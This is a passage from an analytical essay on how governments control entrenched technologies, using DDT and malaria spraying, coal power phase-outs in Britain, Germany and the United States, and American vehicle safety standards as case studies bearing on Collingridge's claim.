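No treaty made South Africa give up DDT, but donors influenced other countries. In 2000 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that Mozambique had stopped using DDT because donors paid for 80% of its health budget and would not allow the insecticide. In *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control*, Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues (2007) date Mozambique's switch to a pyrethroid to 1993 and say that resistance appeared quickly. If South Africa's resistant mosquitoes came from Mozambique, donor pressure may have contributed to the epidemic in both countries.

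A legal exemption can also be hard to use. Uganda sprayed DDT in two districts in 2008, until a court stopped it in a case brought by exporters of organic crops. The order was later lifted, but the government did not resume spraying. Other countries did return to DDT, including Zambia in 2000, Zimbabwe in 2004 and Mozambique in 2005. In 2006 the World Health Organization publicly supported its use indoors.

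The evidence does not support a death toll in the millions from a DDT ban. Most malaria deaths occur in tropical Africa, which the global eradication campaign of 1955 to 1969 largely left out, so there were few large DDT programmes there for a ban to stop. Even in 2010, indoor spraying with any insecticide protected only 5.3% of the people at risk worldwide, and by 2023 that share had fallen to 1.6%, mainly because costs had risen while budgets had not. Hostility to DDT probably did lead to deaths in southern Africa, but probably far fewer than millions, since South Africa had 453 deaths in its worst year. Ending farm use may also have saved lives by slowing the development of resistance in mosquitoes.

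### Why farm use was cheaper to end

Just before the ban, American cotton growers used about 10 million pounds of DDT a year. At the 5 pounds an acre that Louisiana later proposed, this would treat some 2 million acres, or about a seventh of the country's cotton. Even if substitutes had cost an extra $10 an acre, growers would have paid $20 million more a year, less than 10 cents per American. Growers had no equipment that worked only with DDT, and if a substitute failed, they lost part of a crop.

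An earlier ban might have done more harm. In the late 1940s, many cotton growers would have had to go back to arsenic compounds, which are very poisonous and also stay in the soil. But less farm spraying would have kept DDT effective against mosquitoes for longer. These opposing effects make DDT a poor test of the weak version of Collingridge's claim.

Pyrethroids once looked like an ideal substitute for DDT in malaria control because they cost about half as much, but mosquito resistance to them is now widespread. The newest insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT, and Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues estimate that using them makes indoor spraying 16% to 24% more expensive per person. In a 2022 analysis of 13 African countries, spraying cost $7.69 per person a year, so the difference is roughly $1.10 to $1.50.

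Countries used only 369 tonnes of DDT worldwide in 2023. At the usual dose of 2 grams per square metre, and with 30 square metres of wall for each resident, that would protect about 6 million people. On that estimate, replacing it would cost between $7 million and $9 million a year, compared with the $4 billion the world spent on malaria in 2023.

But the extra cost falls on health ministries that have too little money. A ministry that switched from DDT to the newest insecticides on a fixed budget would have to stop protecting 14 to 20 percent of the people it now covers. If it chose a cheaper insecticide and mosquitoes became resistant, people could die before the ministry discovered the resistance. Richer countries could remove much of this difficulty by paying the difference, as they do for factories that give up CFCs, but South Africa still pays for all its spraying itself.

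## Coal power and the cost of compensating those who lose

Germany plans to give up coal power by 2038 and has promised more than €40 billion to the regions, companies and workers that will lose as a result. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station on 30 September 2024 without any such programme. In the United States, the federal government has been ordering coal plants to stay open after their owners decided to close them. All three countries could replace coal with gas, wind and solar power, so technology alone cannot explain why their policies differ so much.

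Scientists advising the American president warned about carbon dioxide in 1965. The first major control came in 2005 with the European Union's carbon market, which requires power companies to hold a permit for each tonne they emit.

### What holds coal in place

A coal-fired power station is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run, and it can last forty years or more. Engineers design the grid around such stations, with high-voltage lines running from the coalfields to the cities. Mines and railways depend on them for business, and local governments depend on the taxes and royalties. Indian Railways earns more than 40% of its freight revenue from coal and uses its freight profits to keep passenger fares low, so commuters in Mumbai also have a small stake in coal.

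In 2000 the researcher Gregory Unruh called this kind of entrenchment "carbon lock-in". Politics strengthens it, for example when cheap coal attracts factories to a region whose voters then elect politicians who protect the mines.

Lock-in can keep a coal plant open even when nobody would build another like it. Suppose an old plant produces 5 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year, costs $30 per MWh to run, and sells its electricity for $45 per MWh. Power from new wind and solar farms costs $40 per MWh, including back-up for calm nights. Power from a new coal plant would cost $70 per MWh because the price would have to cover construction. The old plant's owner has already paid for construction, so the plant can undercut new wind and solar farms.

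Replacing the old plant would cost an extra $10 per MWh, or $50 million a year. If the plant emits a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh and each tonne does $40 of damage, closing it would prevent $200 million of damage a year. Society would gain a net $150 million a year, but the owner would lose $75 million in profit, and the miners and plant workers would lose their wages. The owner and workers therefore have good reason to fight the closure, even though its technical cost is modest.

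A government can pay the owner to close the plant, or it can tax the plant's carbon emissions. A tax of $20 a tonne would raise the plant's running cost to $50 per MWh, more than the electricity sells for, so the owner would close it without compensation. Britain relied mainly on taxes and pollution rules, while Germany added large payments to owners.

### How Britain stopped using coal

Britain had 174 working coal mines in 1983 and six in 2009. The miners' strike of 1984–85 failed to stop the closures. Coal power continued despite them. Coal still supplied about two-thirds of British electricity in 1990, and power stations increasingly burned imported coal. The closures had a greater effect on politics, because Britain had hardly any miners left to oppose the government when it set a date in 2015 for ending coal power. The miners had received redundancy pay, but many former mining towns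 still have fewer jobs per resident than the rest of the country.

Gas caused the first large fall in Britain's coal power. After the government privatised the electricity industry in 1990, companies built gas-fired stations, which were quick to construct and could burn North Sea gas. Between 1988 and 1998, coal generation fell by an amount equal to about a quarter of Britain's electricity supply (Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell, 2021, *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*). The fall then stopped, and in 2012, when coal was cheap, it supplied 39% of British electricity, more than at the end of the 1990s.

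European air-quality rules then led some of the older stations to close. A 2001 directive required large plants to cut sulphur and other pollution. Owners who did not want to pay for the equipment could run a plant for up to 20,000 more hours from the start of 2008, but had to close it by the end of 2015. They chose this option for about 8 of Britain's 28 gigawatts of coal capacity. Some used up their hours quickly while coal was cheap, which helps explain the high figure for 2012.

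The European carbon price was low, so Britain added its own tax in 2013. The tax rose from about £5 a tonne of carbon dioxide to £18 in April 2015. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh) and a modern gas plant about 0.37, so the tax then added about £16 to the cost of a MWh from coal and £7 to the cost of one from gas. Between 2015 and 2016, coal generation fell from 76 million to 31 million MWh, while gas generation rose from 100 million to 143 million. Gas prices also fell in 2016, so the tax did not cause all of the switch. The tax worked quickly because many gas plants had been partly idle.

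Over a slightly longer period, renewables contributed as much as gas.

| Source of British electricity | Change from 2012 to 2016 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Coal | −112 |
| Gas | +43 |
| Renewables | +42 |
| Nuclear and net imports | +7 |
| **Total supply** | **−19** |

Part of the growth in renewables came from burning wood, including at Drax, a large coal station in Yorkshire that its owner partly converted. Total supply fell because demand fell, and the lower demand made it easier to do without coal.

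The government announced in November 2015 that coal power would end by 2025, and later moved the date to October 2024. Coal's share had fallen to about 22% by the 2015 announcement. The deadline mostly confirmed a decline that other measures had caused, though it stopped owners from keeping old stations in case coal became profitable again.

British owners also had little left to lose because their plants were old. Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Prospects for powering past coal*, calculated that Britain's remaining coal plants would average 53 years old by 2025. Those that had closed since 2000 had lasted 44 years. Britain's last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, dated from the late 1960s.

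Electricity customers paid for much of the coal phase-out in small amounts, as motorists did for the lead phase-out. Gas plants usually set the British electricity price, so a tax that adds £7 per MWh to their costs raises the price of all electricity by about the same amount. With sales of some 300 TWh a year, this costs customers about £2 billion a year, or £30 per person. The Treasury received around half of this in tax, and much of the rest went to nuclear plants and wind farms, which sold at the higher price without paying the tax. The £2 billion excludes subsidies for renewables, which cost more but also had other purposes.

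### What Germany agreed to pay

German coal was more entrenched. In 2019 Germany had about as much coal power capacity as all the members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance combined, a group of governments that had promised to phase out coal. Its plants were 30 years old on average, and it mined about half the coal it used. Most of the coal it mined was lignite, a soft brown coal that is too bulky to transport far, so each mine and the power stations beside it depend on each other.

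In 2018 the government appointed a commission that included industry, unions, environmental groups and the mining regions. All but one of its 28 voting members supported a plan to end coal power by 2038. Parliament turned most of the plan into law in July 2020, with these payments:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coal regions, until 2038 | Up to €40 billion |
| RWE, for lignite plants and mines in the west | €2.6 billion |
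| LEAG, for lignite plants and mines in the east | Up to €1.75 billion |
| Older workers who lose their jobs | Up to about €5 billion |
| Owners of hard-coal plants | Set by auction |

Excluding the auctions, this comes to about €49 billion, or roughly €33 a year for each of Germany's 83 million people over the 18 years to 2038. A rich country can afford that, but the lignite industry employed only about 20,000 people, so the regional money alone comes to €2 million per job. Most of that money goes to railways, research institutes and other public projects, which may help the next generation more than the people who are losing their jobs.

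The auctions to close hard-coal plants show how little some of them were worth. Owners named the price at which they would close, and the government accepted the lowest bids relative to the emissions avoided. In the first auction, in 2020, the average payment was about €66,000 per megawatt and the maximum was €165,000. One winner was Moorburg in Hamburg, a 1,600-megawatt plant that had cost about €3 billion and had opened only five years earlier. Even at the maximum price, its owner would have received €264 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost. The plant had already lost most of its value because of cheap renewables and the carbon price.

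The lignite payments were negotiated, and critics thought them too generous. By 2022 the European carbon price was around €80 a tonne. Lignite emits more than a tonne per MWh, so permits alone added over €80 to the cost of each MWh. At ordinary electricity prices, many lignite plants would have lost money and closed without compensation. But after Russia cut its gas exports, electricity became so expensive that lignite was profitable again, and Germany brought some plants back from reserve. The payments look wasteful if carbon prices would close the plants anyway, but more sensible as insurance against years like 2022.

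That October RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 instead of 2038, for the same €2.6 billion in compensation. The 2038 date still applied to the eastern mines. Coal's share of German electricity fell from about 45% in 2013 to just over a fifth in 2024. It might have fallen faster if Germany had not also closed its nuclear plants, the last of them in 2023.

The Netherlands treated owners more harshly. Three of its coal plants opened in 2015, and a 2019 law banned them from burning coal after 2029. RWE demanded €1.4 billion from the Dutch government under an investment treaty. A Dutch court ruled in 2022 that the ban was lawful without compensation, and RWE later dropped its claim. So a government with strong courts and few miners can sometimes make the owner bear the loss.

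### American plants that stay open by order

American coal power declined without a national plan to end it. Coal supplied nearly half of the country's electricity in 2007 and about 15% in 2024. Drilling companies had learned to extract gas cheaply from shale, and wind and solar power also became cheaper. Several of the largest mining companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Mining towns received some federal aid, but far less than Germany has promised.

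The Trump administration has tried to stop the closures using a law that allows the Energy Department to order a power plant to run during an emergency, for up to 90 days at a time. The department issued its first order for a coal plant on 23 May 2025, to J.H. Campbell in Michigan, eight days before the plant was due to close. It has kept renewing the order since.

On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges found no immediate or unforeseen threat to the electricity supply. They also warned that the department's definition of an emergency would invite frequent federal intervention and destabilise the energy market (Howland 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).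 But the court struck down only the first order and did not order the plant to close (Greene 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power*).

The department issued a seventh order for Campbell on 13 November and asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By mid-November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it, according to Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*. The case could go to the Supreme Court.

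*Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. That is about $565,000 for each day since the planned closure, close to the environmental groups' estimate of more than $600,000. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against coal, puts the cost of all such orders, including those for plants that burn other fossil fuels, at over $600 million across six states. Electricity customers pay these costs.

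The U.S. Department of Energy says the orders prevent blackouts. Its *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) announces an order that keeps a coal unit in Orlando available until the end of February 2027. The unit produced 66,230 MWh during a week of winter storms in early 2026, an average of almost 400 megawatts. This is good evidence that the unit was useful in cold weather, but its owner had already planned to keep it running until June 2026, so its output that week does not show what would have happened if it had closed.

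The department also says that more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025. American coal generation rose that year, and eNCA's *The world built more coal power in 2025, but used less* reports that no other major economy increased its coal generation substantially. But *U.S. Coal Power Drops 8% in 2026 as CO2 Emissions Fall 1.7%* (Fazal, 2026) reports that government forecasters expected American coal generation to fall by 8% in 2026. The orders can keep a plant available without making its electricity cheap.

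The owner of the Campbell plant had chosen to close it, but politicians who support coal forced the company to keep it open. Like the refiners who came to favour tighter lead limits, power companies can move their money into the alternative, here gas or wind. Mining towns cannot do this as easily, and their votes matter a great deal in some states.

### Which countries promise to give up coal

Jewell and colleagues tested whether such interests help explain which governments promise to end coal power. They studied 69 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal, and compared the 14 members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance with the other 55. They used a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to find which of eleven national characteristics best predicted membership.

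The best simple model used only two variables. Countries were more likely to join if coal supplied a small share of their electricity and if their government scored well on an index of transparency and freedom from corruption and undue influence. Richer countries were also more likely to join. Heavy air pollution did not make a country more likely to join.

Among the 18 countries that produced over 90% of the world's coal power, only Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia had more than a 5% chance of joining, according to the model. Germany joined later in 2019 and the United States in 2023, which gives the model some support. But the United States has since reversed course, and this shows that joining commits a country to very little.

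The early promises were also modest. Jewell and colleagues estimated that members would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by closing plants before the end of their normal lives, while the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit about 242 billion tonnes, 150 times as much. Most members had promised to close plants that were nearly worn out. This fits the strong version of Collingridge's claim fairly well, since the countries with the most to give up had mostly not tried to phase out coal.

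### The fastest declines on record

Vinichenko and colleagues asked how quickly countries have managed to give up a fossil fuel in the past. They searched the records of 105 countries from 1960 to 2018 for ten-year periods in which electricity from coal, oil or gas declined. To compare countries of different sizes, they divided the fall by the country's total electricity supply, averaged between the start and end of the period. In Britain, coal generation fell from about 136 TWh in 2007 to 23 in 2017, and total supply averaged about 377:

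(136 − 23) ÷ 377 = 30%

No other country with a supply of 100 to 1,000 TWh had matched this. Among larger countries, the United States had the fastest decline in coal, 19% of supply between 2008 and 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the figure for the same decade was 11%. Faster declines happened almost entirely in small countries such as Denmark. A large country has more kinds of plant and more regions with different interests, so the pressures that close plants seldom affect all its plants at once.

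Growing electricity demand makes it harder to cut the use of a fuel, because new power stations must meet the added demand before they can replace old ones. Several growing economies still moved away from oil-fired power quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, because they feared for their oil supply and could switch to coal or nuclear power. Coal's recent decline in rich countries happened while demand was flat or falling.

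The study then compared these records with scenarios for limiting global warming to 1.5°C. In the 35 scenarios with little or no overshoot, coal power in Asia typically had to fall by 31% of electricity supply between 2020 and 2030. That is slightly faster than Britain's record, and Asia has more than thirty times Britain's electricity supply and rapidly growing demand. Two-thirds of these scenarios had no precedent. Asian coal plants were on average 12 years old in 2020, while those in the OECD averaged 31 years when the decline there began.

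Asian coal power did not begin the steep fall that those scenarios required after 2020, so for this decade at least, the historical record was a better guide than the scenarios. Coal power could still decline faster than the record suggests. Solar panels are far cheaper than anything that was available in most of the earlier cases, and a government facing a serious climate disaster might act faster than any has so far.

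### What it would cost to compensate everyone

In *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024) recorded national promises to end coal power and the public money that governments had offered to those who would lose from it. They found 43 countries with a target date and 24, not including Britain, with a compensation policy. Every country with both a large coal fleet and an ambitious promise offered compensation, while 20 countries with small fleets offered none.

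The compensation totals $209 billion, with a plausible range of $163 billion to $258 billion. Germany's share is $66 billion. About half the total is international funding, mostly for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa under agreements with richer countries. Excluding those agreements, 65% of the money goes to regional development, 23% to coal companies and only 6% directly to workers.

Much of the money is uncertain. The total includes $107 billion for the three international agreements, but donors had committed only $25 billion of that when the study appeared. If only the committed money for these agreements is included, the total falls to about $127 billion. The United States withdrew from all three agreements in March 2025.

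To compare countries, Nacke and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide each promise would avoid by closing plants before their usual retirement age. Governments offered an average of $37.50 per tonne avoided. Over the preceding five years, European companies had paid similar prices for permits to emit a tonne, so compensation at this rate is expensive but affordable.

Extending it to the largest users would be much harder. If China and India gave up coal fast enough to limit warming to 2°C, they would avoid about 64 billion tonnes:

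64 billion tonnes × $37.50 = $2.4 trillion

Compensation for a coal phase-out in line with 1.5°C would total $3.2 trillion. The yearly payments would about equal all the development aid that rich countries gave in 2021 ($176 billion). No country in the study was spending more than 0.1% of its national income a year on compensation from its own budget. China and India would probably have to spend more than that or get help from abroad, and neither has promised to end coal power.

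These totals are based on a small number of countries, most of them European. Wages are lower in India than in Germany, so Indian workers and regions might accept less compensation per tonne. But Chinese and Indian plants are young, and the coal industry there supports far more people, which could raise the amount needed. The range of $1.9 trillion to $6.1 trillion for the 2°C case is therefore a better guide than the central figure.

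Nacke and colleagues conclude that compensation is essential for a large and rapid phase-out. They found that governments with ambitious plans have paid it, but this does not prove that the plans would have failed without it. Britain and the United States reduced coal use quickly without paying plant owners to close. But British miners had already lost their jobs, and a president later promised American mining towns that he would reverse the decline. Refusing compensation may therefore save money at first but make the phase-out easier to undo.

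### Have cheap renewables ended coal's entrenchment?

World coal capacity was about 2,175 gigawatts at the end of 2024. Global Energy Monitor's *The world is using less coal, even as it builds more* (2026) reports that it grew by 3.5% in 2025, which would bring it to about 2,250 gigawatts. Coal generation fell by 0.6% that year, so the average plant produced roughly 4% less electricity.

People who think coal's entrenchment is ending point to figures like those in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026), which reports that renewables together overtook coal as the world's largest source of electricity in 2025. Christine Shearer, who led Global Energy Monitor's annual coal report, argues that the new plants in China and India result from old decisions. The news site Reccessary quotes her as saying that solar and wind had undercut these plants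 by the time they opened.

Baystreet.ca's *Coal Remains The Undisputed King Of Global Power* takes the opposing view, stressing that coal still produces more electricity than any other single source. It cites an International Energy Agency figure of 10,974, evidently in TWh a year. This appears to conflict with Lempriere's figure because his adds wind, solar, hydropower and other renewables together. Nearly 11,000 TWh would mean that coal plants run at little more than half their capacity, so the world could burn much more coal without building new plants.

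That spare capacity mattered in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East cut shipments of liquefied gas and made gas expensive. Power companies in Asia and Europe turned back to coal, according to the IEA. The agency had forecast a slight fall in world coal demand for 2026, but now expects demand for all uses to rise by 1.2% to a record 8.94 billion tonnes (Nordqvist 2026, *IEA forecasts record global coal demand after gas prices climb*). It still expects demand to peak before 2030 and then decline gradually.

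Since 2024, China has also paid coal plant owners a fixed yearly amount for each kilowatt of capacity, to keep plants available even when they produce little. This makes sense for a grid with a lot of solar power, which needs another source of power on winter evenings. It also gives owners a steady income from plants that would otherwise lose money. As batteries get cheaper, the technical case for these payments will weaken, but the owners will still want them.

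Shearer's explanation covers only part of the construction. Global Energy Monitor's *New data insights global coal plant tracker* reports that China opened over 30 gigawatts of coal capacity in the first half of 2026, 85% of the world total, and that companies there proposed another 69.3 gigawatts. Proposals had risen for five straight years, so they can't all be left over from before renewables became cheap. But the authorities issued permits for just 8.6 gigawatts in those six months, which suggests that much of what companies propose may never be built.

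Cheap renewables have weakened the case for building new coal plants much more than the case for keeping existing ones running. The world added 97 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2025, the most in ten years, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025*. If these plants last forty years, they could run until 2065. Governments have offered an average of about $0.8 billion in compensation per gigawatt, mostly for old plants. At that rate, closing the 2025 plants early would cost $78 billion, more than Germany's whole programme.

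## Car safety and control without removal

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports that 28,183 Americans died in cars and light trucks in 1960 and 21,696 in 2012, although Americans drove four times as many miles in 2012. Without phasing out the car, the federal government made carmakers build new cars in which people were more likely to survive a crash. This looks like successful late control, because few technologies were as entrenched as the car. But Americans depend on cars at least as much as they did in 1960, so it may also show how little a government can change once a technology is entrenched.

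### When safety meant better drivers

By 1965 Americans owned about 75 million cars, and roughly four in five households had at least one. Road crashes killed about 47,000 people that year. Carmakers and most safety officials blamed drivers. They had some reason to, since most crashes follow a driver's mistake. They campaigned for driver education, stricter policing and better roads, and paid little attention to the car itself.

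A car's design affects whether people survive a crash, even when a mistake caused it. In the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired faces smashed against dashboards, urged carmakers to pad them. Hugh DeHaven, who studied crashes at Cornell University in the 1940s and 1950s, emphasised what engineers now call the second collision, when the people inside hit the car's interior after the car has stopped.

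A person moving at speed *v* who stops over a distance *d* slows at an average rate of *v*² ÷ 2*d*. In a crash at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), a belted driver who stops over half a metre, as the front of the car crumples, slows at about 18 times the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted driver keeps moving and hits the dashboard. If the dashboard dents by only 5 centimetres, the driver slows ten times as fast.

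Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts in 1956. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Collingridge expected competition to narrow firms' options in this way.

### The law of 1966

Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed carmakers for deaths that better design could have prevented. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension could make the car hard to control in a sharp turn. A government study later found that the Corvair handled no worse than similar cars, so Nader's best-known example was one of his weakest. He had a stronger case against faults that many cars shared, such as rigid steering columns.

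General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate committee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously that summer. The act required the government to set minimum standards for new vehicles. Each standard must be practicable and set a result that anyone can test. Carmakers certify their own cars and do not need approval for each design.

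The first federal standards took effect in January 1968. Nearly all new cars already had lap belts in front, because several states required them, and the new rules added shoulder belts. Steering columns had to yield in a crash instead of striking the driver's chest. Windscreens needed a tougher plastic layer between the sheets of glass, so that a person's head would stretch it instead of breaking through. The new windscreens prevented many severe cuts to the face, but Kahane does not count them among the features that saved lives.

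Carmakers could make these changes fairly cheaply because they redesigned their models every few years anyway. A new steering column did not need new roads or a new fuel. It also cost about the same per car however many older cars were on the road, so waiting did little to raise the control cost. The harm from waiting was mostly the deaths in the meantime, which the control cost does not include.

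### New cars and cars already on the road

"Retrofit" can mean adding safety to an established technology, as the 1966 act did, or adding parts to cars that people already own. American standards have rarely required the second kind. Like catalytic converters, safety features spread as owners replaced their cars.

Suppose there are 100 million cars, and each year owners scrap the oldest 8 million and buy 8 million new ones. If every new car has a certain feature, 90% of all cars will have it after 90 ÷ 8 = 11¼ years. If cars last longer and owners replace only 6 million a year, reaching 90% takes 15 years.

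Kahane's figures are similar. All new cars had energy-absorbing steering columns by 1968, and 91% of cars on the road had them in 1979, eleven years later. Frontal airbags were in 99.5% of new cars by 1995 but did not reach 90% of cars on the road until 2008, thirteen years later, even though nearly a quarter of cars already had one in 1995. Carnegie Mellon University's *Driver Warning Technologies and Partial Vehicle Automation* (2021) notes that vehicles can now last 15 to 20 years or more.

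This part of the response time depends on how long cars last, so it only modestly supports the weak version of Collingridge's claim. A safety rule in 1925 would also have taken years to reach most cars, though probably fewer, because new cars make up a larger share of a fast-growing fleet.

Retrofitting is easiest when the part is cheap and the owners are easy to find. From 2001, for example, the government required trucking companies to put reflective tape on older heavy trailers, eight years after requiring it on new ones.

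The Takata recall was much harder. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate to inflate its airbags. After years of heat and moisture, this chemical can burn too fast and burst its metal container, throwing fragments at the people in the car. The defect has killed at least 28 people in the United States. Recalls began in 2008, spread nationwide in the mid-2010s and eventually covered about 67 million airbags.

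Carmakers had replaced about two-fifths of the recalled airbags by autumn 2017 and two-thirds by the end of 2018. By 2022 the recall had grown, and about 11 million airbags, a sixth of the total, still needed repair. Replacements were scarce at first, and many older cars had changed hands several times, which made their owners hard to trace. A programme to add belts or new steering columns to the cars of 1968 at their owners' expense would probably have done worse, since the airbag repair was free and the defect could kill. But old cars, unlike asbestos in buildings, go out of use without anyone paying to remove them.

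### The long dispute over airbags

An airbag inflates a fraction of a second after a crash begins and protects people who are not wearing seat belts. That mattered in the 1970s, when most Americans did not wear them. The government proposed the first airbag requirement in 1969, but soon broadened it to "passive restraints", which could be airbags or belts that fastened automatically.

Carmakers objected to the cost and doubted that airbags were reliable. A court blocked the rule in 1972 because the test dummies were not consistent enough. Many 1974 models had a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. In 1977 the government ordered passive restraints for cars from the 1982 model year, expecting them to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year once every car had them.

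The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. It argued that carmakers would meet it almost entirely by installing automatic belts that owners could detach, so the rule might achieve little. The insurance company State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was arbitrary. The justices reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the government should at least have considered requiring airbags. They wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. *State Farm* made it harder for an agency to abandon a rule, unlike the 1991 decision striking down the asbestos ban, which made it harder to adopt one.

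In 1984 the government ordered passive restraints again, but promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat belt laws. Carmakers therefore lobbied for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few met the conditions, so the passive restraint rule survived. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety features saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988, and credits most of the increase to the belt laws. The fight over airbags may have saved more lives in those years by increasing belt use than by putting airbags in cars.

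Carmakers then found that airbags helped to sell cars. The share of new cars with an airbag rose from 1% in 1988 to 51% in 1992. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. That deadline came 29 years after the first proposal.

Early airbags could kill a child or a small driver because, to pass the test, they had to inflate with enough force to stop an unbelted adult man. Airbags killed nearly 300 people in minor crashes between 1990 and 2008, most of them in cars built before carmakers made airbags less forceful in the late 1990s.

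### What the features saved and what they cost

To estimate how many lives each feature saved, Kahane started with studies that compared deaths in the same models just before and after they received it. He then worked backwards from actual deaths. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Airbags cut the risk by 25.3%, so without them there would have been 381 ÷ 0.747 = 510 deaths. Belts cut it by 42%, so without belts as well there would have been 879. Steering columns cut it by 12.1%, so with none of the three there would have been 1,000. The three features together saved 619 lives.

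The costs come from *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024), which covers the federal motor vehicle safety standards. Engineers took vehicles apart, weighed the components and estimated the cost of the materials and labour in each. They multiplied the result by 1.51 to cover overheads and dealers' margins.

| Feature | Lives saved in 2012 | Cost per new car in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | $206 |
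| Frontal airbags | 2,930 | $365 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 2,407 | $25 |
| Side-impact protection, including airbags | 1,512 | $480 |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | $103 |
| Antilock brakes | None counted | $402 |
| Tougher windscreen glass | None counted | $8 |
| **All features, including others** | **27,621** | **$2,428** |

Belts saved five times as many lives as frontal airbags for a little over half the price. The 2012 figure for stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is low because only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it. Stability control also needs antilock brakes, which cost about four times as much as it does. Airbags saved far fewer lives than the government in 1977 expected passive restraints to save, partly because belt use had since risen so much.

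All the features made up 9.2% of the average price of a new car. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, put the total cost between 1968 and 2019 at just over $1 trillion, including fuel to carry the extra weight, and valued the benefits at $17.3 trillion. Most of that is the value they placed on life and health, but savings on expenses such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars alone came to $3.7 trillion.

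In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over the same period. That figure overstates the law's effect, because it includes deaths prevented by features that carmakers added voluntarily. Simons and colleagues attribute about 63% of the benefits, by value, to the government's requirements. Even that share is strong evidence against the strong version of Collingridge's claim.

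### Did drivers take more risks?

All these estimates assume that people would have driven the same way without the safety features. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that they would not. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to be careful, and may drive faster or pay less attention.

Suppose a seat belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40%. If the driver then has 67% more crashes, the driver's overall risk of death is about the same as before, because 1.67 × 0.6 is about 1. Pedestrians have no belt, so their risk rises by the full 67%.

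Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict what death rates would have been without the new standards, and compared them with the actual rates up to 1972. Total deaths were about as high as he had predicted, but fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died than he had predicted. He concluded that drivers had offset the whole gain.

John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that reasonable changes to his equations led to the estimate that the standards had saved a substantial number of lives. Leon Robertson compared older and newer cars on the road in the same years. He found that fewer people died in the cars that met the standards, and that those cars did not kill more pedestrians.

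State seat belt laws provided a better test because they took effect at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that the laws reduced deaths among car occupants and had no clear effect on deaths among other people. The reduction was smaller than federal estimates implied, probably partly because the most reckless drivers were the least likely to obey the laws.

The best evidence for Peltzman's idea concerns brakes. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with antilock brakes had about as many crashes as drivers without them, and observers who did not know which taxis had antilock brakes rated the drivers who had them as riskier. Drivers can feel better brakes on every trip, but they notice a collapsible steering column only in a crash. Drivers probably do offset some improvements, but the evidence is strongly against Peltzman's claim that riskier driving cancelled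 the benefits of the standards as a whole.

### What the standards left alone

The standards did little to change how much or how fast Americans drive. About two-thirds of American workers travelled to work by car in 1960, and 85% did in 2019. Suburbs spread along wide, fast roads, and many people could not reach a shop or a job without driving. When Collingridge described the car as very hard to change, he had in mind its engineering, its pollution and its effects on social life, and a safer steering column does not change the last two. The standards are therefore strong evidence that a government can reduce one kind of harm after a technology is entrenched, but only weak evidence that it can reduce people's dependence on that technology.

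Driving more slowly and less often saved many lives after the oil crisis of 1973. Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in early 1974 to save fuel, and high fuel prices discouraged driving. Deaths among occupants of cars and light trucks fell by about 7,600 in a year. By comparison, Kahane estimates that all the safety features then in use saved about 2,500 lives in 1974. But drivers resented the limit, and Congress repealed it in 1995.

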